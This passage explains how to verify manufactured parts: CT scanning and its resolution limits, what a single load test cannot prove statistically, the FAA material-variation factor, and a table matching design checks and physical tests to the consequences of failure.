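Measuring a part is better than load testing it for finding a wrong dimension. An inspector can check hole positions, thickness and fillet radii with a coordinate measuring machine, which touches the part with a fine probe, or use an optical scanner to record the entire visible surface. Neither method can measure the inside of a closed cavity.

Computed tomography (CT) can show the geometry inside a part. The scanner takes X-ray images from many directions and reconstructs the part as a three-dimensional grid of small cubes. This is valuable for 3D-printed parts with internal channels because it can reveal leftover powder or a closed passage. Thick or dense metal absorbs too many X-rays for a clear image, so a large steel part may be impossible to scan well.

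The size of the cubes limits what the scan can show. If the example bar's 200 mm length spans 2,000 cubes, each is 0.1 mm across. A 1 mm fillet in place of a 4 mm one leaves the surface up to 1.24 mm out of place, or about 12 cubes, which is easy to detect. A 3 mm fillet leaves it up to about four cubes out of place. A crack 0.01 mm wide is a tenth of a cube across and would probably be invisible.

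A part made accurately from a faulty file will match that file, so the inspector should compare the scan with the independently approved model and also measure the critical features against the requirement list. The supplier's copy of the file is not a suitable reference if the supplier has converted or repaired it for its own machines.

### What one successful test cannot show

A single test covers one part under the loads the engineers applied, but material strength, surface finish and workmanship vary between copies. If one randomly chosen part passes, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of such parts would pass. To claim with the same confidence that at least 90% would pass, it would need 29 passes in a row. Few companies could afford to break 29 large parts, so they combine a few tests with analysis, material data and inspection.

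If a manufacturer relies only on tests for a metal aircraft structure with a single load path, the FAA allows it to account for material variation by multiplying the flight loads by 1.15. If the example bar were such a structure, its limit test load would rise from 32 to 36.8 kN and its ultimate test load from 48 to 55.2 kN. A structure with several load paths doesn't need this correction.

A test also covers only the loads engineers apply. A bracket that survives a straight pull may buckle when pushed or crack when it vibrates. Engineers sometimes combine load cases in one test, each critical for a different part of the structure, but someone still has to identify those cases by analysis.

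The tested part may not represent the released design either. If a technician finds a closed bolt hole and drills it open so that the part fits the test rig, the test will validate the corrected part, but the error will remain in the CAD model and the next workshop will repeat it. Any correction made by hand should stop the release until someone has updated the model and checked it. The inspector should also measure the test part before anyone applies a load.

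### Matching the check and the test to the consequence

The table is a suggested starting point based on these rules and their weaknesses. It isn't an official scale, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Where a law, a contract or an industry standard requires more, that requirement applies. An engineer should move a part down one row if its shape is unlike anything the company has tested, or if nobody can inspect it in service.

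Every row applies only after someone has compared the CAD model with the requirement. In every row where people could be hurt, a part that will be loaded repeatedly needs a fatigue assessment, because a static test reveals little about fatigue.

| If the part fails | Who checks the design | Physical test and measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces it cheaply, as with a desk lamp | The designer, using scripted measurements | Try the first part in use |
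| It causes costly damage, but injury is unlikely | A colleague who didn't design it, with a hand calculation | Measure the critical features of the first part; add a proof test if the loads or supports are uncertain |
| It could seriously injure someone | A separate team that builds a new analysis from the requirement list | Test a prototype to ultimate load and compare it with the prediction; measure the critical features of every part |
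| It could kill people | A separate organisation using a different method, with a written list of every joint, feature and load stage it checked | Test to failure, and run a fatigue test if loads repeat; measure every part, with CT for hidden features, and proof-test each one where practical |
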